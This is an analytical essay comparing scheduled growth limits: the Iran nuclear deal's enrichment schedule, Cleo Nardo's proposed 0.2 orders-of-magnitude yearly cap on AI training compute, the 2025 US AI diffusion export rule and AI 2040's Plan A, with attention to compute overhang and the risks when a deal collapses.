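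UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual procedure in the JCPOA. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. They had a reason to act then, because they would lose the procedure in late October, when the resolution behind the deal was due to expire, ten years after it took effect.

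The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, Vice President Vance said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026), and the United States and Iran set a 60-day timetable for a final agreement, which they did not reach. In November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said he had not answered Vance's later proposal to resume talks because Trump had torn up an agreement that Vance had signed, according to TASS's *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal*.

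By early December 2026 no new limits were in force. The IAEA reported in November that inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's head had earlier said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but since then they have inspected only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

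### Evidence about the pace and evidence about the departure

The three-year growth schedule was due to start in January 2026, seven months after the first strikes and more than six years after Iran's first breaches, but it never began. The case therefore does not settle whether the United States and Israel would have tolerated a breakout time that shrank by a few months a year. It is still evidence that rivals can negotiate a detailed schedule for growth, down to the number and performance of the centrifuges, and that inspectors can verify a fixed limit in the years before growth starts.

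The strikes fit the theory of preventive war only loosely. Breakout time had fallen to about a week by March 2022, more than three years before the attack. If the speed of the shift in power alone had determined the timing, an attack would have made more sense while breakout time was still falling, so something else must also have influenced it.

The clearest evidence concerns what happens when a party leaves. In the bargaining model, the rising side cannot be trusted to keep its promises once it is strong, but here the United States, the stronger side, broke the agreement first, after a change of president. In the 2015 interview, Obama was asked about Scott Walker, a likely Republican candidate who had promised to revoke the deal on his first day in office. Obama said he was confident that any elected president would know better than to question the government's power to make such agreements.

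The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran less protection against a US withdrawal than it gave the other countries against an Iranian one. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so the other countries would have had warning if it left. They could also restore UN sanctions within about a month of a complaint. If the United States left, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping the limits itself. After the US withdrawal in 2018, Iran did so gradually, perhaps to leave room for sanctions relief to return. But each step also gave Iran experience with better centrifuges, so the original terms were worth less to the other countries by the time the parties discussed restoring them.

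## A 58% yearly limit on training-compute growth, proposed in 2023

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo proposed a cap on the growth of everyone's AI training runs that would last until 2050, whereas Iran's enrichment plan would have capped the growth of one country's capacity for three years. Nardo (2023) made the proposal in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The figure of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, came from Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI.

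### The formula and its starting date

The target sets one ceiling for every developer in the world:

largest permitted run = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP.

The ceiling doubles every 18 months.

| 1 January | Largest permitted run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2037 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10²⁹ |

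The starting value of 10²⁴ FLOP was Nardo's estimate of the largest runs in 2022, so the proposal backdated its baseline by more than a year. If the ceiling had started from the largest run on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit could have got one by stalling the talks while runs grew. Germany did something similar when it enlarged its naval programme just before Haldane arrived to discuss slowing it.

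Nardo modelled the target on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C. That goal gave governments a number to agree on while they still disagreed about policies and reasons, and Nardo deliberately left both out of the AI target. The 2°C goal differs in limiting a level rather than a growth rate. Scientists can also measure temperature without anyone's permission, whereas AI companies mostly keep the size of their training runs secret.

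The post does give an economic argument for going slowly. Nardo estimates that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock as large as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and concludes that faster growth would bring little extra benefit. The post offers no evidence for this estimate. The 0.2 figure comes from the period before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, when training runs grew at about that rate, according to Nardo.

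### Models the limit would have delayed

Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and calculated that the target would have delayed the model's release from March 2023 to 29 March 2029. The table applies the formula to later estimates.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | First permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | January 2024 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | August 2028 |
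| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | April 2035 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | mid-2035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | late 2036 |

The figures for GPT-4 and the two Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI come from Epoch AI. Those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, come from Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). The article warns that all such numbers are estimates because the companies do not publish details. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) takes the same figure for Astra from a New York Times article, so it and Internazionale probably rely on the same estimate.

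On these numbers, Astra used more than a hundred times the compute the limit allowed for the month of its release. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that it was also OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, and that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online. Under the limit, a run four times the size of Astra's would have to wait until about 2040.

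Many models besides Astra appear to have exceeded the target. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP in training, an amount the target would not allow until January 2027.

Errors in the compute estimates have a fairly small effect on these dates. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models whose training compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the ceiling grows exponentially, an error of that size moves a model's permitted date by about 1.7 years, compared with a delay of ten years.

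### What a limit on compute alone would slow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six times. Nardo used a trend of 0.5 OOM a year. Measured in OOM, the target of 0.2 a year is less than a third of Epoch's long-run trend, compared with two-fifths of Nardo's.

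Better methods add to this growth. Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, and other estimates go as high as 6. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because they depend on which result the researcher holds fixed. That choice can make a large difference. For example, Epoch finds that the price of running models has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level of performance held fixed.

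The table shows how fast effective compute would grow with the current fivefold growth in training compute and with the proposed 1.58-fold growth.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective growth a year, no limit | Effective growth a year, with limit | Years to a thousandfold gain, no limit | Years to a thousandfold gain, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 1.58× | 4.3 | 15 |
| 3× | 15× | 4.75× | 2.6 | 4.4 |
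| 6× | 30× | 9.5× | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The limit would delay a thousandfold gain in effective compute by more than ten years if there were no algorithmic progress. Because it restricts only compute, effective compute could still grow by a factor of 4.75 to 9.5 a year at realistic rates of algorithmic progress, and the delay would be one or two years.

The calculation assumes that methods would improve at the same speed with or without the limit. They might improve faster, because developers could use the chips they saved for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies already use a lot of their compute to test training recipes. Methods might also improve more slowly, if the benefits of some improvements only appear in very large runs.

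Recent history suggests that the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of the pace of AI. Between Grok 3 in February 2025 and Astra in September 2026, the compute used in the largest run with a published estimate roughly doubled, which is close to the rate Nardo proposed. Over the same period, the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, kept rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without step-by-step reasoning at only 6 points a year. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend before Astra.

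The comparison is rough because it rests on two runs by different companies, measured by different people, and a developer may have trained something larger that no outsider has estimated. Epoch's fivefold figure, by contrast, is an average over the top models since 2020. But if the estimates are roughly right, a 58 percent limit starting from Grok 3 would have made little difference to the largest runs, and the models would have improved quickly anyway. Transformer similarly observes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without making it markedly better than smaller rivals.

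Growth in training compute may slow even without an agreement. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, and making them longer than that would not make economic sense. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

### Chips that the limit would leave unused

The most carefully discussed objection concerns compute overhang, the stock of chips that could suddenly go into a much larger run if the limit ended or someone broke it. In the comments under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one reader argued that AI training can outgrow computing in general only while it takes a rising share of the world's chips, so it must eventually slow to the pace of hardware. A limit below that pace would build up an ever larger overhang, which someone could use to rush ahead of everyone else. The reader wanted a limit slightly above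 the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Another commenter pointed out that Nardo's target already met this condition, since it doubles every 18 months, and the first reader agreed. This reply still holds for the price of computing, though barely. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, so a developer that used the whole allowance would have to raise its spending on the largest run by only about 6 percent a year, after inflation. Training costs are currently rising 3.5-fold a year.

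The reply is much weaker on the number of chips. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued under the limit, the ratio of yearly chip output to the largest permitted run would grow about 1.6-fold each year, or tenfold in five years. Manufacturers might make fewer chips if developers could not use them for bigger runs, but customers would still want chips to run finished models.

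The first reader's account of the transition has held up well. Epoch AI notes that the top developers' compute has been able to grow faster than total supply because they do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on how fast factories can produce chips. The reader later added the caveat that hardware progress might speed up once AI systems help design and make chips.

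Another commenter thought the overhang was worth accepting, because stopping defectors from exploiting idle chips might be easier than learning very quickly how to make powerful AI systems safe. Stopping defectors depends on how soon others would notice a defection, as it did with Iran's centrifuges.

### Late entrants and the backdated baseline

Another commenter thought the ceiling had to start from the most capable existing models. Otherwise every developer that had not built its own GPT-4 would have to agree to be a "2nd-class" entity until 2029. Nardo replied that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked even though it let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten others with embargo or invasion, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power, and that several countries outside the treaty had built bombs anyway. The commenter was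 right about OpenAI, but governments would enforce a limit like this one, and some governments can make such threats.

Nardo's post is unclear about whether models already above the ceiling could stay in use. The formula implies that no such model may exist, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Elsewhere the post describes the target as a moratorium on models *exceeding* GPT-4 and expects the economy to go on absorbing GPT-4 itself. The first reading removes the leader's advantage, and with it most of the leader's reason to sign. The second preserves that advantage only until the shared ceiling rises past the leader's model and rivals can catch up. A limit on each party's own growth would not let them catch up.

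If the parties had signed in March 2023, the ceiling would have taken six years to reach the compute used to train the best existing model. If they sign in late 2026, it would take about ten. If runs keep growing by 0.7 OOM a year while the ceiling rises by 0.2, each year without an agreement adds two and a half years to the wait. Backdating the baseline removes the reward for stalling, but it also makes the target harder to accept as the talks go on. Resetting the baseline to about 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of Astra's run, would avoid the wait but reward the developer that had trained the largest model before the talks.

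### A fixed rate or an adjustable one

One commenter asked why the plan should allow a fixed exponential at all, and guessed at motives such as letting off steam in the AI industry or making the plan look reasonable to policymakers. The commenter preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better, arguing that climate targets do not allow a fixed rise in temperature every decade. The reply was that the target would in effect be a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had already overshot it. That does not justify a fixed exponential, since growth would resume in 2029 whatever researchers had learned by then. Bargaining theory offers a better justification, because a predictable schedule lets each side see how large the next shift will be.

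Other commenters wanted to limit results instead of compute. One suggested capping the yearly improvement in the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks, which would cover gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as from larger runs. Another commenter compared this to the way economists measure inflation, and proposed keeping the limit on compute but adjusting it by the basket. The next day the first commenter pointed out that developers would have an incentive to move into new kinds of task that the basket did not cover. A possible fix was to test existing general models on each new task, and let specialised models improve from that starting score at the same rate as the rest of the basket.

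Epoch's index is now close to such a basket, but its zero point is arbitrary, so a limit would have to be set in points per year rather than percent.

Nardo's preferred measure, the "effective training footprint", already adjusts for some gains in efficiency. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a result by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses the innovation rises by the same factor. The measure also counts the compute of any earlier model that a developer builds on, and adds up the parts of a system that combines several models, so a developer could not escape the limit by splitting a run into stages.

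If this rule were applied to all algorithmic progress, it would be far stricter than Nardo's yearly table suggests. If methods improve threefold a year, the largest permitted run in actual FLOP would have to shrink by almost half each year, and if they improve sixfold, by about three quarters. Assuming threefold yearly improvement since 2022, the ceiling in January 2026 would have been about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one six-thousandth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4.

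## Scheduled ceilings on chip exports: the US diffusion rule of 2025

Nardo's limit of 58 percent a year never became law, but in January 2025 the US government issued a binding schedule for the growth of computing power in other countries. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, limited the advanced AI chips that buyers in most of the world could install up to the end of 2027. For approved data-centre operators, the ceiling rose each quarter. The rule limited stocks of chips rather than the size of training runs, and it set no ceiling on computing power inside the United States.

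The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The case is therefore evidence about how a government designs such a schedule and what objections it meets, but not about how the schedule would have affected anyone's growth.

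### Who could buy, and how BIS counted chips

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) treats three groups of countries differently. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, France and Germany, could receive chips almost freely. BIS would continue to refuse licences by default for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, every other country fell into a middle group. This group included India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, as well as Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union. The scheduled ceilings applied to this group. A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a firm with a Chinese parent faced refusal wherever it built.

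BIS counted chips in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip twice as fast used up twice as much of a ceiling, so faster chips got no extra allowance, unlike faster centrifuges under the formula in Iran's enrichment plan. TPP ignores memory speed, which can matter more than peak speed when a chip runs a trained model.

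### The ceilings and how fast they rose

Each country in the middle group received an allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until the chips it had licensed since January 2025 reached that limit, and would refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its allocation doubled. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards the limit, and neither did orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year.

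The country allocation capped the total number of chips, so a country could have used all of it in the first few months and then waited until 2028, for which BIS had set no figure. A company from the middle group could get more chips only by becoming a National Validated End User, the rule's term for an approved operator. The operator had a ceiling in each country where BIS approved it, separate from that country's allocation. The table gives the ceilings from the regulatory text and converts them into H100s.

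| Quarter | Ceiling (million TPP) | H100 equivalents | Rise on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | – |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 50% |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 33% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 20% |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 42% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 29% |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 23% |
| 2027 Q1 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 19% |
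| 2027 Q2–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 0% |

If BIS had approved a Polish company to run data centres in Poland, the company could have had up to 100,000 H100s installed by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. Its ceiling would have grown by 170 percent in 2026 and 19 percent in 2027. Average growth over the two years would have been 79 percent, or 0.25 orders of magnitude, a year, a little faster than Nardo's target.

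The ceiling rose very unevenly, by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter for the next year, and then it stopped rising. A schedule meant to keep each shift in power small would have avoided the 42 percent jump in a single quarter.

The ceilings were also high. Running at a third of their peak speed, 320,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the published estimate for GPT-6 Astra, in less than four months. To prevent such runs, the rule separately barred approved operators from training the most advanced closed models outside the allied countries without BIS's permission.

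According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the controls on these models started at 10²⁶ operations. They exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The limit on training would therefore have risen whenever a developer in any country, including China, released a stronger open-weight model. Operators could still run finished models for customers and fine-tune an advanced model using up to a quarter of its original training compute.

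The operator ceilings did not limit any country's total, because the rule set no maximum number of approved companies. Ten approved companies in one country could have installed 3.2 million H100s by 2027. BIS could have kept the total lower only by refusing approvals, so its discretion mattered more to a country's growth than the published schedule did.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a different status that let them build almost anywhere without further licences. They could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries and at most 7 percent in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Because these limits were shares rather than fixed amounts, the companies could still choose how fast to grow. An American cloud company with two million H100s could have put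 140,000 of them in Brazil, and 280,000 once it had doubled its total.

### How BIS planned to check compliance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have counted chips before they left the seller. Each licence application had to state the chips' total processing performance (TPP) and include a purchase order, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on that order. Licences would normally last one year instead of four, which made them harder to stockpile. BIS also planned to publish each country's use of its allocation. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which include most of the advanced chips on the market.

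After delivery, BIS would have relied largely on the operators to track the chips. Twice a year they had to report the chips in each data centre and any they had lost, damaged or resold. National operators also had to list their customers. BIS could review operators' records and visit their sites. Applicants for national approval had to show that they could prove their chips were still in the right country, for example by timing signals between the chips and a nearby secure server.

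The security conditions required operators to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators could not have windows in server rooms, and needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They had to vet staff with unescorted access and stop using advanced chips from Chinese companies. To prevent theft of stored models, they also had to restrict any connection through which someone could extract a model's parameters in six months or less.

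An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and its access to further chips. This would have slowed its later growth, but the United States had no way to take back chips the operator had already installed. BIS also required operators to have procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips, so it evidently took seriously the risk that a host government would take them. In that event, the high ceiling would have let the government gain a lot of computing power at once.

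### The arguments for the rule and the reasons for its repeal

The Biden administration wanted to keep the most capable AI systems in the United States and allied countries while still selling chips widely. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in those countries and counter evasion of existing controls, which buyers could get around by obtaining chips through third countries. In its preamble, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) cites assessments by US agencies that advanced models could help people without expert knowledge develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

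BIS also defended the schedule in a set of questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), saying that a "three-year roadmap" would give companies predictability and limit the spread of the largest clusters "at any given time". This reasoning resembles the bargaining argument for a predictable rate cap, but BIS wanted to preserve an American lead and did not present the slower pace as a way to give other countries time to negotiate.

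In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents American chipmakers, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and said that it risked undermining American leadership. SIA objected that the country quotas covered a vast array of ordinary products, including consumer products and older chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, although BIS had claimed that the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave most AI technology alone.

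The objection about consumer products and small clusters is weaker than it sounds, because buyers in the middle group did not need a licence for chips that the maker had not designed or marketed for data centres, and the exception for 1,700 H100s a year would have covered many small clusters. SIA had a better case on older chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the controls covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. That threshold was fixed, so the rule would have applied to a growing share of ordinary chips as the technology improved.

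The Trump administration gave two main reasons for the repeal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule did rank close partners such as Poland below others, but its effect on innovation is unknown because the requirements never applied. When newspapers reported in March 2026 that a similar system might return, the Commerce Department called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

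US policy has since moved from capping each country's chips towards restricting who may use them. In January 2026 BIS began to review sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, and limited them to half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States (BIS, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the diffusion rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries.

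### A pace that one state sets for others

Under the diffusion rule, the US government decided how fast others could increase their computing power and accepted no limit on its own. A cap on only one side can enlarge a shift in power. Epoch AI finds that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock of chips had grown at that rate from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, it would have become about six times as large, while an approved operator's ceiling rose 3.2-fold. The operator's largest permitted share of the world's computing power would have halved. A country that had used up its fixed allocation and had no approved operators would have kept about a sixth of its earlier share.

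Most of the countries that faced ceilings were customers of the United States rather than military rivals, so nobody expected them to fight over the loss. They could instead, for example, buy as many chips as possible early, turn to Chinese suppliers or develop their own. The conditions for approved operators ruled out advanced Chinese chips, but a company that never applied for approval could still buy them. China had no schedule, since BIS presumed that it should refuse every licence. For China, the rule mainly closed indirect routes to American chips and offered nothing in return.

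The limited countries also had no procedure for changing the ceilings. Anyone could comment, and BIS (2025) received 67 comments, but the comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying. BIS and three other US departments were to review the allocations for later years among themselves. A government could double its allocation by giving assurances, but BIS had set the size of that increase in advance. By contrast, the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a say in any extension of its limits.

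The schedule could change with American policy. A company that had paid for the security required to reach 320,000 H100s by 2027 had no guarantee that BIS would not lower the ceiling. BIS instead removed the ceilings altogether after four months, without negotiating with the countries they covered. Individual countries have bargained with Washington since then. Tom's Hardware reports that the licences for recent sales to the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Those talks covered the terms for buying chips but did not settle how fast either side's computing power should grow.

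## A US–China schedule for slower growth: AI 2040's Plan A

The United States wrote and dropped the diffusion rule on its own. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China set the pace of AI together. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

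The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

The group wrote a story instead of a policy paper because, as Kokotajlo put it in a Lawfare podcast, many ambitious plans turn out not to work once someone thinks through how to carry them out. AI 2040 assumes that the US government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own incentives and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario can therefore show whether the steps fit together, but it is weak evidence that any American government would take them.

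### The steps of the deal

The deal starts with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and large data centres' electricity use. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives the team's estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips then move to licensed data centres that auditors from the other country can inspect.

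Next, the whole world stops training new models but keeps running finished ones. The pause lasts through a long negotiation over the rules for resuming training.

Training resumes under a rule called total research transparency. Every leading AI company must publish its algorithms and let outsiders examine its models. The companies keep the trained parameters secret, because a covert project could use them and because anyone who has them can easily remove a model's safeguards. If one government dislikes a method that a company in the other country has published, it can press for a ban. As Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, companies that cannot hoard breakthroughs are expected to have less reason to race for them.

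The two countries then cap AI capabilities, raising the cap by the same amount at the same time, and limit how fast companies may add computing power and robots. Governments auction permits for this new capacity and pay the proceeds to their citizens. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the cap at about the level of the best human experts, and for several years AIs at that level work mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

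The last element is a way to undo the growth if the deal fails. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need a regular encrypted message from the other country to keep running. AI 2040 calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. It predicts that if the deal dissolved, the United States and Canada would immediately try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to prevent this. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

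### The growth schedule

In one of the scenario's supplements, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 percent a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. By the start of 2040, the stock would be roughly 10,000 times as large as in 2030.

The first phase does not slow hardware growth, because its fivefold rate is double the current 2.5-fold rate for chip sales. The middle of the range for the later years is 0.2 OOM, the same rate Nardo proposed in 2023, but Nardo's limit applied only to the largest training run, while Plan A's applies to every chip in the world.

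The slowdown comes from limiting software progress. Companies may keep looking for better algorithms, but the Consortium (the governments in the deal) decides which ones are too dangerous to use. If algorithms stopped improving and the largest runs grew at the same rate as the stock of chips, effective compute would grow fivefold a year until the end of 2033 and about 1.6-fold a year after that, compared with about 15-fold at today's rates.

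Even under the deal, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

### Why the authors prefer growth to a full stop

AI 2040 treats a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious option, but says that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three. If an AI deal will probably end too, AI 2040 recommends using the time it provides to have more capable AIs help make their successors safe.

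Cheating is also more likely to succeed the longer the slowdown lasts. If the inventory misses 1.5 percent of the chips, a government could use them for a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on a university's computers, and inspectors could not find every computer that powerful.

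These arguments depend on how long a deal would last. Plan A concedes that a halt would be better if the deal were stable and if more capable AIs did little to help with safety. In the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be on the scenario's team put the chance that a covert project succeeds undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then at about 50 percent. If the risk of the deal dissolving or degrading were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent a year, or one in five over the first three years.

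### What a collapse would release

AI 2040 considers a collapse about as likely as not, so the state of the world at that point matters a great deal. Tom Davidson examines this in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses "dry tinder" to mean compute overhang, in which he counts unused methods as well as unused chips.

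Davidson starts from AI 2040's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The schedule adds about two tenfold increases by the start of 2033, so an explosion that began then would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

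The table applies the same method to each year, with an assumed growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year from 2034. Its figure for 2033 is slightly higher than Davidson's because it does not round growth to whole tenfold steps.

| Start of year | Stock of compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of an explosion (2030 = 1) | Time for an explosion that would take a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
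| 2031 | 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 2033 | 130 | 29 | 12 days |
| 2034 | 630 | 91 | 4 days |
| 2037 | 2,500 | 240 | 1.5 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last column is a breakout time, like the one in the nuclear deal with Iran. Iran's growth schedule would have cut that time from 12 months to about 5 over three years. Plan A's schedule would cut it from 12 months to 12 days, also over three years, with two-thirds of the drop in the first year.

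The figures for the late 2030s are probably too extreme. The fivefold estimate may hold for one tenfold increase in compute but not for four, because some research steps take time however many chips are available. For example, a training run has to finish before anyone can learn from the result. But the objection does not depend on such high speeds. If each tenfold increase made an explosion only 2.5 times faster, a year-long explosion would still shrink to about eight weeks in 2033 and nine days in 2040.

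Software adds to the overhang. A country that broke the deal could immediately use every method that companies had published and the Consortium had banned. The table does not include that gain. The number of projects able to start a fast explosion would also grow as more companies and countries acquired enough chips.

Davidson concludes that if the deal collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without the deal. The pause itself would also be unstable, Davidson argues, because a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to start first. In Powell's theory, such an advantage from striking first can end bargaining even while both sides are growing at an agreed rate. A smooth schedule therefore limits shifts in power while everyone complies, but it makes the shift after a breach larger.

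How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an uncontrolled explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster would do little additional harm. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the deal might cause one.

### Whether anyone would carry out the destruction

AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the overhang, which Davidson had raised when commenting on a draft. If both countries lost their new data centres as soon as the deal failed, neither could use the extra compute to race. Each would be left with a reserve in "cold storage", in the same proportions as before the deal.

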